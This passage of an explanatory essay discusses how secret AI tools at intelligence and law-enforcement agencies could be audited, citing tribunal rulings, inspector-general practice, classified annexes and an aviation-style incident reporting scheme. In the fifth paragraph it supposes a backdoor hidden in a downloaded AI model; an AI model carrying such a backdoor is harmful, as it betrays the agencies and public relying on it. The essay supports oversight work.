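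Courts don't always accept the national security argument for secrecy. On November 19, 2026, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ordered the government to acknowledge whether it had given Apple a secret order, reportedly to weaken the company's encryption, according to Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order*. The group says the government had relied on an "unsupported claim" of a risk to national security.

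One middle course is to let auditors with security clearance see everything and publish only part of what they find. The US Department of Justice's inspector general did this in December 2022, sending the FBI a classified memo which warned that parts of the bureau's response to changing technology, including the danger of surveillance, were inadequate. The inspector general's office later disclosed that the memo existed and made two recommendations, and that the FBI agreed with both. This gave attackers almost no useful information, and the auditors could still report publicly that the FBI's new team later handed over a single page of analysis.

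Cleared auditors still need to understand AI, and the Justice Department struggles to match private salaries for technical staff. Auditors also have to choose to examine the systems. New Zealand's specialist watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS), didn't wait for a breach before putting a review of the agencies' AI tools into its 2023–24 work programme, according to IGIS's *Global AI frameworks and regulation*.

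When a report has a classified annex, the public part gives the conclusions, while cleared legislators receive the technical details separately. The British Parliament's intelligence committee similarly sends the prime minister a full report and publishes a version with asterisks in place of secrets. The public at least learns that a problem exists. But the prime minister can insist on deletions after consulting the committee, and a member who thinks the published version is misleading can't explain why.

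Neither arrangement quickly warns other agencies that use the same model, but confidential incident reporting could. In aviation, NASA has since 1976 collected reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses, removed the names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who send them. If the FBI found a backdoor in a downloaded model, a similar scheme could alert every other agency using that model without revealing which case had exposed the backdoor. But a central collection of unfixed weaknesses would be a valuable target for spies.

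Auditors could also publish totals. Suppose they reported that they had tested 80 of an agency's AI tools against attack, that 12 had failed and that the agency had fixed five of those within six months. These numbers are invented, but Congress and the public could use real ones to see whether anyone was checking and whether the agency acted on the results. An attacker would learn that seven tools were still weak, but not which seven or how to exploit them.
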